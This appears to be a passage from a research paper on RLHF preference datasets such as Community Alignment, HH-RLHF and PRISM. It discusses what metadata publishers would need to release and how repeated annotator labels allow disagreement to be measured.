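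The varied responses in Community Alignment come from a special instruction, and each depends on those the model wrote before it in the same set. A publisher would therefore have to store each response's probability given that instruction and the earlier responses, rather than its probability under the ordinary prompt. They would also have to keep the instruction and the order of the responses. Measuring feature coverage doesn't require these records, because anyone with the text can compute $\Sigma$ using an encoder of their choice.

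Repeated labels are the most expensive to collect. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so nobody can measure disagreement on them directly. The summarisation data usually have one label per pair, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used the pairs with several labels to build training sets of 2,000 comparisons with high and low agreement. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. With ten labels, the standard error of a prompt's win rate is up to 16 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an even split from near-unanimity but not from a 60% majority. Having the same person label some pairs twice, weeks apart, would help separate noise from lasting disagreement. Publishers that filter their data could also release the discarded labels.
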